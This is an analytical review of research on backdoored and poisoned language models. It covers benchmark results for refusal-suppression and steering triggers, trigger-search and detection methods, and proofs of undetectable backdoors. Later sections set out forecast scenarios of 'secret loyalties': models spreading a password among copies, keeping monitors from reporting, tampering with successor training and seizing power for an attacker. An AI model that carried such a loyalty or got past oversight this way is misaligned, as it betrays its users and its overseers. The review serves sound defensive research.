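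To find out whether the ToxScreen backdoors work, Hughes and colleagues use a different judge for each payload. The judge for entity steering labels each answer negative, neutral or positive towards Musk, or "not applicable" if the answer doesn't discuss him. The success rate is then

negative answers ÷ answers that discuss Musk

This stops a model that is generally negative from counting as a successful attack on Musk. But the success rate can mislead if the model avoids discussing him. If a model receives 60 questions about Musk, discusses him in only 20 answers, and is negative in 18 of those, its success rate is 90%, although only 30% of the questions received a negative answer. Reporting how many answers discuss the target would solve this.

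(The main text of the paper names Llama-3-8B as the entity judge. According to the appendix, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the headline rates, and Llama judged only the trigger searches, where Claude would have cost too much.)

The table shows the percentage of test inputs on which the payload appeared, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
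| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal suppression | 11 → 38 | 13 → 22 | 1 → 64 | 23 → 82 | 45 → 79 | 0 → 40 |
| Misclassification | 13 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 14 → 100 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 70 | 8 → 96 |
| Sentiment steering | 2 → 83 | 1 → 85 | 2 → 5 | 1 → 71 | 3 → 75 | 1 → 8 |
| Entity steering | 0 → 95 | 0 → 63 | 3 → 92 | 0 → 97 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 100 |

Hughes and colleagues describe the success rates as high, but 6 of the 24 are below 50%, and each cell shows only the strongest of several backdoors, so a typical attack in the benchmark did worse. How well each payload works also varies by model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the easiest model to stop from refusing and by far the hardest to turn into a bad safety classifier, so the success rate for one payload doesn't reliably predict the rate for another, even in the same model.

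The poisoned Gemma fails the second condition for a good backdoor because it complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. An ordinary safety test would have caught that.

A backdoor that worked only on requests from its training data would be of little use to an attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained the refusal payload on one public collection of harmful requests and tested it on three unseen ones. They report in the post that the attack worked on all three, based on results averaged over two triggers. They also trained a model to label code as safe when a trigger was present, and the same trigger made it label other kinds of content as safe.

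### Triggers that nobody planted

The backdoors also generalised to tokens other than the planted trigger, which is less useful to an attacker. To search for triggers, Hughes and colleagues added thousands of random tokens to harmful requests, one at a time, and found that many of them set off the payload. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of the requests. In the Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe".

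According to the table, the Qwen model with the strongest backdoor of that kind labeled only 1% of harmful messages "safe" when they had no trigger. If both figures describe the same model, it seems to have learned to respond to almost any stray token instead of the planted word. The rate without a trigger would not reveal this fault, because ordinary test prompts contain no stray tokens. A good test of specificity therefore also needs prompts with unrelated words where the trigger would go.

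Similarly, when the planted triggers were names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked as triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger caused backdoored models to give harmful answers.

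Low specificity makes an attack easier to notice because an auditor can trigger it by accident. If exactly one token out of 24,000 works, an auditor who tries 100 different tokens has a 0.4% chance of finding it. If 1% of tokens work, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%. A high success rate then makes a working token obvious once the auditor tries it. An auditor might dismiss a token that unlocks one more request in twenty as noise, but not one that unlocks nearly all of them.

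Some attackers would accept this risk. Pathmanathan and colleagues count many working variants of a trigger as a strength, but those variants are paraphrases that the attacker can generate on purpose. Random tokens that activate the backdoor just as well help the auditor more than the attacker.

The tests of ordinary ability also show side effects. In the paper, Hughes and colleagues claim "negligible degradation on clean tasks" because the average score on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the matched control's. In the post, they report that scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by roughly −7.5 to +10 points. The two claims are compatible, since a 10-point change on one test moves the average of four by only 2.5 points.

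Refusal suppression lowered the TruthfulQA score, while the two payloads that make a model more negative raised it. The increase shows that the poison changed the model's behavior when the trigger is absent, although a higher score isn't degradation. The post describes these side effects more bluntly than the paper does, and says that simple backdoor methods often damage models so much that nobody would deploy them.

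Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for unusual TruthfulQA scores. This would be difficult under their own threat model, because they measured the changes against clean controls, which the defender doesn't have. Comparing a suspect model's score with the original's published score wouldn't establish whether the suspect model has a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also change the score.

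### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues count a search as successful only if it finds the planted trigger, not another string with the same effect.

**Token look-up**, the simplest method, adds each candidate trigger to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the payload appears. The paper describes a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, while the post gives 12,000 plus a short list of likely triggers. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In the weaker cases, other tokens produced the payload more often than the trigger did, and the trigger ranked 23rd for OLMo's safety classifier and 345th for refusal suppression in Qwen.

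Hughes and colleagues say in the abstract that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is true only in a narrow sense. For the Qwen classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the other candidates also worked, so a defender would learn little from the ranking. The post concludes more cautiously that triggers are hard to recover consistently.

Hughes and colleagues also gave the look-up help that a real defender wouldn't get. They put the trigger on the list and added each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Even with this help, testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers per model. A search over all pairs of those tokens would have 576 million candidates, and a trigger such as Gen-Z slang isn't a particular string. Hughes and colleagues expect the method to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

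The look-up's success rates aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table either. The refusal trigger succeeded 97% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo in the look-up, compared with 82% and 64% in the table. This is probably because the look-up used a refusal classifier as its judge, while the table used a judge that checks for actual harm.

**Gradient search** builds a string instead of trying strings from a list. It calculates which changes to the string would make the model more likely to begin its response with "Sure, here is", keeps the best change and repeats. It found ordinary jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, because the search stops at the first string that makes the model comply. A version that also suppressed the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

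**The curvature-based scan** tries to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves the mechanism that produces it in place, while a planted trigger bypasses the mechanism. If *B* is the strength of the refusal signal, *θ* the model's weights and *x* the input, they calculate

M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the signal's dependence on the weights. They take the largest value that this effect reaches in any direction, called σ₁, and compare it with and without a candidate trigger *c*:

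ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate has cut the refusal signal off from the weights that normally produce it. The method needs a measure of the behaviour inside the model, so for the sentiment payloads it uses a signal for negative tone instead of the refusal signal.

The paper reports that keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the post, Hughes and colleagues report a recovery rate of 42% for the curvature score combined with the refusal signal, and 0% for both kinds of gradient search. That comparison favours the scan, which only has to pick the trigger from a list, while gradient search has to construct it. The paper also gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs another test on new models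 with the cut-off fixed in advance. The filter also can't separate the Biden trigger from related phrases that weren't planted, because the Trump and Obama phrases had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, below both cut-offs.

A defender who can't find the trigger might try to remove the backdoor without it. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads from their models, or half of another kind of layer. The average success of refusal suppression fell from about 21% to 10% and 7%, while scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 75% of their original level. They infer that the backdoor was more fragile than the models' general ability, but guessing scores about 25% on MMLU. Measured relative to the score from guessing, the models lost about 42% of their ability, which is much closer to the backdoor's loss of 52% to 67%. Sentiment steering was no more fragile than general ability.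 When they deleted 90% of the components, negative answers rose to between 61% and 81% as MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Testing a clean model with the same deletions would show whether the judge was simply labelling broken text as negative.

### Looking for a trigger without knowing the payload

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that doesn't require the defender to know the payload. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then checks which fragments cause the unusual patterns of attention and output that triggers produce.

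AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the sleeper agents that write vulnerable code. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%. The scanner works best on fixed triggers, which a model can repeat word for word.

A broader trigger leaves much less for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text, a plain question about a book title, wouldn't have set off the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but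 failed in more realistic settings.

### How the attacker's training changes the detection rate

A detector's score also depends on how the attacker trained the models in the test. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* using RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to classify film reviews and hateful posts. They planted each backdoor at three training intensities. *Moderate* training used typical settings, *conservative* training stopped soon after a weaker version of the backdoor began to work, and *aggressive* training continued long after that.

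They then tried three detectors. Two use gradients to search for a string that changes the model's labels. The third is a classifier trained to recognise poisoned models from weight statistics of 100 models, half of them poisoned. On a standard benchmark, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of poisoned models.

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, the third detector's success on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. These figures count only poisoned models, so they don't show how many clean ones the detectors would have flagged.

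Aggressive and conservative training seem to defeat detectors for different reasons. After conservative training, the trigger still works but its effect is weaker, so a search may reach it without identifying it. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so a gradient search has nothing to guide it towards the trigger. It also moves the weights further than in any of the third detector's examples.

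The aggressively trained hate-speech classifiers had success rates of 100% for all three triggers, compared with 88% to 98% after moderate training. A higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily make a backdoor easier to detect. In ToxScreen, the backdoors that responded to many tokens besides the trigger were the easiest to notice, so specificity may matter more. This evidence is indirect because one set of experiments used small classifiers and the other used chat models.

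Most ToxScreen models have a poison rate of 10%, so it isn't clear how well the results would hold for other training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues suggest that detector developers should include models trained at different intensities.

An attacker can also try to hide a backdoor by training the model to stay as close as possible to the original on ordinary inputs. When Hughes and colleagues did this with some models, the average success of refusal suppression fell from about 39% to 9%. Sentiment steering still worked about 68% of the time in the three smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both payloads failed and the model lost roughly half its general ability.

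### Backdoors that no test can find

Experiments can only show that particular detectors failed, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every practical detector. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

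They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the poisoned model from one that the company trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the *black-box* version of the definition, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. In the *white-box* version, the auditor also has the complete model, including its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) later extended the white-box result to more kinds of model.

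| Proof | Kind of model | What the auditor has | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first proof | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second proof | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features | The full model and training data | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard to solve |
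| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer scrambles before release | The full scrambled model | One-way functions and a strong form of scrambling exist |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

The first proof uses *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The poisoned model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. An auditor would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor by testing, which is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

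An auditor who reads the model's code or weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. Even then, without the key, no efficient method would find an input that triggers the payload, so the backdoor is *unelicitable*. Under ToxScreen's measure, every search on this model would count as a failure, yet a defender who saw the signature check could refuse to use the model.

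In the second proof, the company follows an agreed training method on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. The altered numbers look random to any efficient test, which hides the backdoor even from an auditor who can read everything. But anyone who sees one ordinary input and its triggered version can work out the key and use it on other inputs, which the signature version prevents. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make the signature version survive any amount of ordinary gradient-based training, but they leave open whether this second backdoor would survive further training.

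These proofs are about classifiers, and the white-box one covers networks far simpler than a language model. Kalavasis and colleagues go further by assuming that honest developers also scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets. This scrambling, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, preserves what a program does but makes its workings unreadable. It can therefore hide a backdoor, and a scrambled model isn't suspicious if every developer scrambles theirs. They extend the argument to language models by also assuming a way to conceal messages in ordinary text, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that such obfuscation is still impractical, and that the earlier white-box proof doesn't apply to models with pretrained weights.

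The proofs therefore show that a model from an untrusted source can pass every practical test and still contain a backdoor. They don't show that the backdoors in current language models are undetectable, and many of those in ToxScreen are plainly detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection. For example, a client could check that the company carried out the training correctly, but the check must also cover the random numbers used. The client could also add noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, which works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change.

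### Hidden backdoors and harmful ones

The proofs apply whatever the classifier is for. If the bank's model sorted holiday photographs instead of loan applications, the backdoor would be just as hard to find but would do almost no damage. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of a successful attack that also ignores what the classifier is for. It compares the poisoned model's error rate on ordinary inputs, and the rate at which it fails to give the attacker's answer on triggered ones, with a clean model's error rate on ordinary inputs. The attack succeeds if both rates stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's rate as the training data grows. An attack that only makes a model mislabel holiday photographs can meet this definition.

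Dangerous payloads can also be easy to detect. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a payload that prints a command to download and run an attacker's program. The command was identical in every poisoned example, so it appeared in training far more often than any ordinary answer, and the model's confidence was unusually steady when it produced the command. Their detector flags an answer when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, and it caught nearly every triggered answer in most tests. It would probably be much less effective against jailbreaks or slanted political answers, because their wording changes each time.

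*LLM Forensics* (2026) planted a harmless payload that switches the model from English to French or German. Features inside the model distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The language switch and the command are therefore both easy to detect, although only the command could give an intruder control of a computer.

Resistance to detection affects harm by giving the backdoor more time to work:

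total harm = average harm per activation × number of activations before someone stops it

Hiding a backdoor can increase how long it goes unnoticed, but not how much harm it does each time it is triggered. A model that occasionally switches to German could go unnoticed for ten years and cause little more than confusion, while an agent that runs the attacker's command might do serious damage the first time.

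## Passwords and hidden loyalties

In most backdoor experiments, the attacker chooses a payload in advance, such as a command or a slanted answer. An attacker could instead give the model a goal and let it work out how to pursue that goal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. This actor, called the *principal*, might be a state, a company or an executive.

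A January 2026 research note from Forethought describes two attacks that give a model a hidden loyalty and one that only removes a model's refusals. The author calls the note rough, and it reports no experiments. Its scenarios are forecasts, and the author believes the attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

### Three attacks on future models

**A refusal-removing password** makes the model obey any instructions that follow it. An employee of an AI company could use it to get the model's help planting a loyalty in the company's next models, for example by hacking into the training system and adding unlogged data. The password might also work on the models that monitor the company's systems, so that they don't report the attack.

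**A loyalty password** switches on a hidden goal. In Forethought's scenario, an insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt. Copies of the model that read it pursue the goal and pass the password to other copies they work with. Once most copies have it, they tamper with the training of later models, which eventually seize power for the attacker.

**A permanent loyalty** needs no password, because the model pursues the goal all the time. If AI does nearly all of a company's research, a loyal model can pass the loyalty on to its successors until every advanced system the company builds has it.

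The author considers the refusal-removing password a lot less worrying than the other two attacks, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. He or she doesn't argue for this ranking at length. One likely reason the password is less worrying is that a person who has it still has to plan the attack and give the instructions, while a loyal model can plan for itself in thousands of copies at once. The password may be harder to defend against because it is, according to the note, the easiest of the three attacks to carry out, and because it gives an auditor no goal or favoured person to look for.

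The refusal criterion therefore works best for the attack that worries the author least. A model with a hidden loyalty might never do anything that a clean model would refuse. For example, it could choose one set of training data over another or recommend that the company postpone a particular safety test, and a clean model would do either if asked. A defender of the criterion could again apply it to an honest description of the payload, since a clean model would presumably refuse to help one person take control of all its successors. But an auditor sees only separate choices, each with a plausible explanation, and asking whether a clean model would refuse them won't reveal their shared purpose.

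The ranking is one author's judgement about how someone might use AI to seize power. It doesn't show that removing refusals is a minor attack on the models people use now. A password that unlocks help with hacking could do harm as soon as someone types it, whereas the two loyalty attacks require a model that can plan and has the opportunity to act.

### What a success rate can count

An attack success rate is a good measure for the password that removes refusals. A researcher can add the password to several hundred harmful requests and count how often the model actually helps. This test wouldn't show whether the password can take over a monitoring model or whether the model can complete a long, difficult attack, so those need separate tests.

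With a loyalty password, the researcher can still insert the trigger, but the right action depends on the situation and is often to do nothing. Suppose a model receives the password in 200 tasks, 5 of which offer a real chance to help its principal, and it takes 4 of those chances. Its success rate is 2% over all the tasks and 80% over its opportunities. The 80% is more useful because the 2% makes the attack look like a failure. But to calculate it, someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity, and the model may recognize some that the researcher missed. The password's spread also matters, because a single insertion could reach most of the system if each copy of the model that reads the password passes it to more than one new copy on average.

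A permanent loyalty leaves nothing to insert and no fixed output to count. The calculation with all four rates fails too, because there is no untriggered condition to compare with. (Strictly, this attack is a backdoor only if an opportunity to help the principal counts as the trigger.)

A researcher can avoid this problem by varying who benefits. They give the suspect model and a clean control the same decisions twice, once where the suspected principal would benefit and once where a comparable person would. The figures in this invented example are the share of decisions that favour the person named.

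| | Suspected principal | Comparable person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect model | 14% | 6% |
| Clean control | 7% | 5% |

The suspect model favours the principal by 8 points and the control does so by 2, perhaps because the principal is more famous. The remaining 6 points are evidence of a loyalty, but they don't measure how much the decisions matter. A loyal model might behave impartially a thousand times and then sabotage one important training run.

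Forethought proposes contests between a team that plants an attack and a team that tries to detect it. The attackers win if their model avoids detection and then misbehaves in deployment, so researchers have to measure both detection and misbehavior. Forethought also suggests test situations that are partly unknown to both teams, because real attackers and defenders won't know exactly which high-stakes situations a model will face. Otherwise, the attackers could train the model on the test itself, and a model that had only learned the answers would appear to have the planted goal.

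### An experiment with a narrow loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested some of these measures on Qwen models of three sizes. They trained the models to encourage a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help a particular politician. In all other conversations, the models were supposed to behave normally. This payload meets the refusal criterion, so the experiment provides little evidence about a loyalty that works through ordinary-looking advice.

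Lamerton and Roger report how often the model showed the loyalty when it should have, which is close to a success rate, and how often it correctly held back. The table compares their main 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained without examples of when to hold back.

| Measure | Main model | Version without such examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty appeared when it should | 69.5% | 77.0% |
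| Held back when the user's views weren't extreme | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| Held back when a different politician would benefit | 100% | 81.0% |

The second version would be the stronger attack if judged by success rate alone. But it encouraged extreme action on behalf of the wrong politician in 19% of tests, mostly for politicians similar to the principal, so it seems to have learned a broader loyalty than intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites this experiment as evidence that loyalties don't spill over into other behaviour, which fairly describes the main models but not the second version.

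Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without access to their weights or training data. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, no technique detected the loyalty in any model, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. With the name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

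A Forethought author guessed in January that audits like these could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. These results are evidence against that guess for a narrow loyalty. A permanent loyalty might be easier to catch because the auditor would have more chances to see it.

An automated auditor called Petri also generated scenarios and tested each model in conversation, and Lamerton and Roger labelled the results by hand. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of its 20 audits. The original model of the same size, without loyalty training, gave similar-looking answers in 70%. Without this control, the 40% would look like a successful detection.

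The loyalty was also much weaker in unfamiliar situations. Lamerton and Roger trained three further models on data that was 3% to 12.5% poisoned. The loyalty appeared 55.5% to 64.5% of the time in conversations written to test for it, but in only 3 of 60 of Petri's audits with full information. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the training produced especially narrow behaviour and that a better-funded attacker could close the gap. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that an attacker can plant a conditional response that favours one politician, but weak evidence that the model pursues that politician's interests as a goal.

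Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Another language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning each one was. In the set that was 12.5% poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. A sample of 100 from that set would contain about 12 poisoned conversations on average, so most of them probably got a lower rating. In the set that was 3.125% poisoned, 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating was poisoned. A company can use this method only if it has kept a complete record of its training data.

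An auditor without the data could test likely principals one at a time. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. But the auditor also has to guess which condition triggers the loyalty. Testing 25 principals under 40 possible conditions, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 audits.

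*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests other tests, such as checking whether a model agrees to more harmful requests when it thinks a particular person is asking. It warns that a competent attacker would train the model to pass the obvious versions. The article offers no experimental results for these tests, but they could be tried on the 56 models in *AuditBench*, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). These models have hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked, including secret loyalties to particular countries.

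A loyalty can also appear without an attacker. In July 2025, people found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The agenda's definition covers only loyalties that someone caused on purpose. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model by what it does and what its makers disclose, without mentioning intent. That definition suits auditors better, because tests of a model's behaviour can reveal favouritism but not its origin.

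### Is a loyalty a different kind of attack?

A hidden loyalty is arguably different in kind from a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response. An attacker who plants a loyalty gives the model only a goal, rather than deciding during training what it will do and when. The model then has to identify the principal and what they want, recognize an opportunity, estimate the risk of getting caught, and choose an action. If training has to teach all of this, a loyalty should need far more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough to train a backdoor that produces gibberish.

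This argument is weakest in its assumption about how much the model has to learn. A capable model already has information about the leaders of large countries, their goals and how a secret agent would behave. A short prompt could get it to play that role, so training might only have to link the role to a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues that supports this. They mixed a small number of examples in the persona of Adolf Hitler into harmless training data, with specific formatting as the trigger. The model behaved normally in most contexts but adopted the persona when the formatting was present.

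The argument can be narrowed to the model's disposition. Even if the model already has the knowledge, training still has to make it act reliably on the principal's behalf, including in situations unlike any of the examples. Imitating a famous person for a few sentences is much easier than pursuing someone's interests strategically over months of work. On this view, a loyalty probably still needs more data than a fixed response, but how much more is unknown, and a clever attack might eliminate the difference.

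Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to plant a fixed trigger that made the model declare its love for the politician. The trigger worked every time after 896 examples, whereas the narrow loyalty needed roughly 60,000 conversations to reach about 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. This supports the view that complex behaviour takes more data, but it doesn't show that goals are a separate category. Unlike the one-sentence declaration, the loyalty also required overcoming the model's reluctance to encourage violence and teaching it to distinguish between similar politicians and between similar users.

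**A model's abilities limit how sophisticated a payload can be.** If a model can't plan a deception, no poisoned data will make it scheme successfully for an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), which *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites, shows that training data can pass on a behavioural trait even after filtering. That makes the method hard to defend against, but we can infer little from it about how much harm the method would do. The trait might be a fondness for one country or, in a much more capable model, conceivably a plan to serve that country's government.

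A severity rating therefore has to specify the attack, the model and what the model can access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes a similar point by listing conditions for a catastrophe: the attacker has to succeed in training the intended loyalty, the model has to be able to hide it, and the model has to be capable enough and deployed where it can act. The article forecasts that the last condition will hold once AI can automate AI research, which nobody could confirm by testing a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers can, however, plant the same loyalty in increasingly capable models and measure whether the harm grows. Lamerton and Roger's models had activation rates of about 70% at all three sizes, but this measures how often the loyalty appeared, not how skilfully the larger models pursued it.

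### Secret triggers that protect the owner

Some researchers plant triggers to protect a model and call them "positive backdoors". Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that the name makes a mechanism sound safe because its purpose is good. They prefer "Secret Alignment", a neutral term for any hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour. They examined three published methods and ran their own tests on Llama-2-7B models.

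| Method | What the trigger does | Whose boundary it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SudoLM | Unlocks restricted knowledge, such as medical answers | The owner's limits on what users may obtain |
| SafeTrigger | Makes a model refuse harmful requests after a customer has fine-tuned it | The provider's limits on use |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Produces a phrase that identifies who made the model | The maker's claim to ownership |

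SudoLM works like a refusal-removing password. With the key, the model answers questions it would otherwise refuse, so it could meet the refusal criterion. It isn't an attack, though, because the model's owner planted the trigger and decides who gets the key. SafeTrigger uses a trigger to restore refusals instead. The provider adds it to every prompt, hidden from the customer, in case the customer's training data has weakened the model's safety training.

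Li and Kim found that all three methods could fail. Users without the key who asked SudoLM directly for restricted medical knowledge got past the restriction 0.27% of the time, but this rose to 45.73% when they used jailbreaks, such as writing the start of the answer for the model. Another version of SudoLM restricts facts about certain fictional authors, and direct questions got past that restriction 66.94% of the time. With SafeTrigger, the model gave harmful answers to about 5.5% of harmful requests, but this rose to 18.76% when a customer planted a competing trigger through the fine-tuning data.

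The fingerprint appeared every time Li and Kim used the correct trigger, and it survived further training. But it also appeared more than half the time when they used a wrong secret in a similar format, so a thief who guessed the format could find the fingerprint and try to erase it. The maker can also use each fingerprint only once, because proving ownership reveals the secret.

Li and Kim recommend treating such methods as "not secure by default" until tests have covered six properties. Effectiveness corresponds to an attack's success rate, harmlessness to its effect on utility, and efficiency to the resources it needs. Persistence means the same as it does for attacks. Robustness means that nobody can bypass the trigger, override it or set it off by accident. Reliability means that the method creates no new risks in real use, such as a false claim of ownership.

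They also ask researchers to state the threat model and to test both under attack and in normal conditions. The demand for testing is a judgment about who should bear the burden of proof. The failure rates come from experiments on one small, old family of models, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

Li and Kim also argue that the failures occur because each extra judgement gives the model another chance to go wrong. A fingerprint only has to link one phrase to another, whereas SudoLM has to judge whether a question is restricted and then whether the key is present. This explanation fits their results, but three methods that differ in many other ways are too few to test it. If it is right, a permanent loyalty should be even harder to make reliable, since it involves more judgements than any of these methods.

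An owner needs much better scores on the six properties than an attacker does, because an attacker may need the trigger to work only once, while an access control has to hold against everyone who tries to get past it. Even at SudoLM's best bypass rate of 0.27%, someone who asked 1,000 restricted questions would get about three answers without the key. The control also has to survive updates. After Li and Kim fine-tuned the medical version on ordinary instructions, its accuracy at separating permitted from forbidden requests fell from 93% to 72%, so the owner would have to plant the trigger again after each update.
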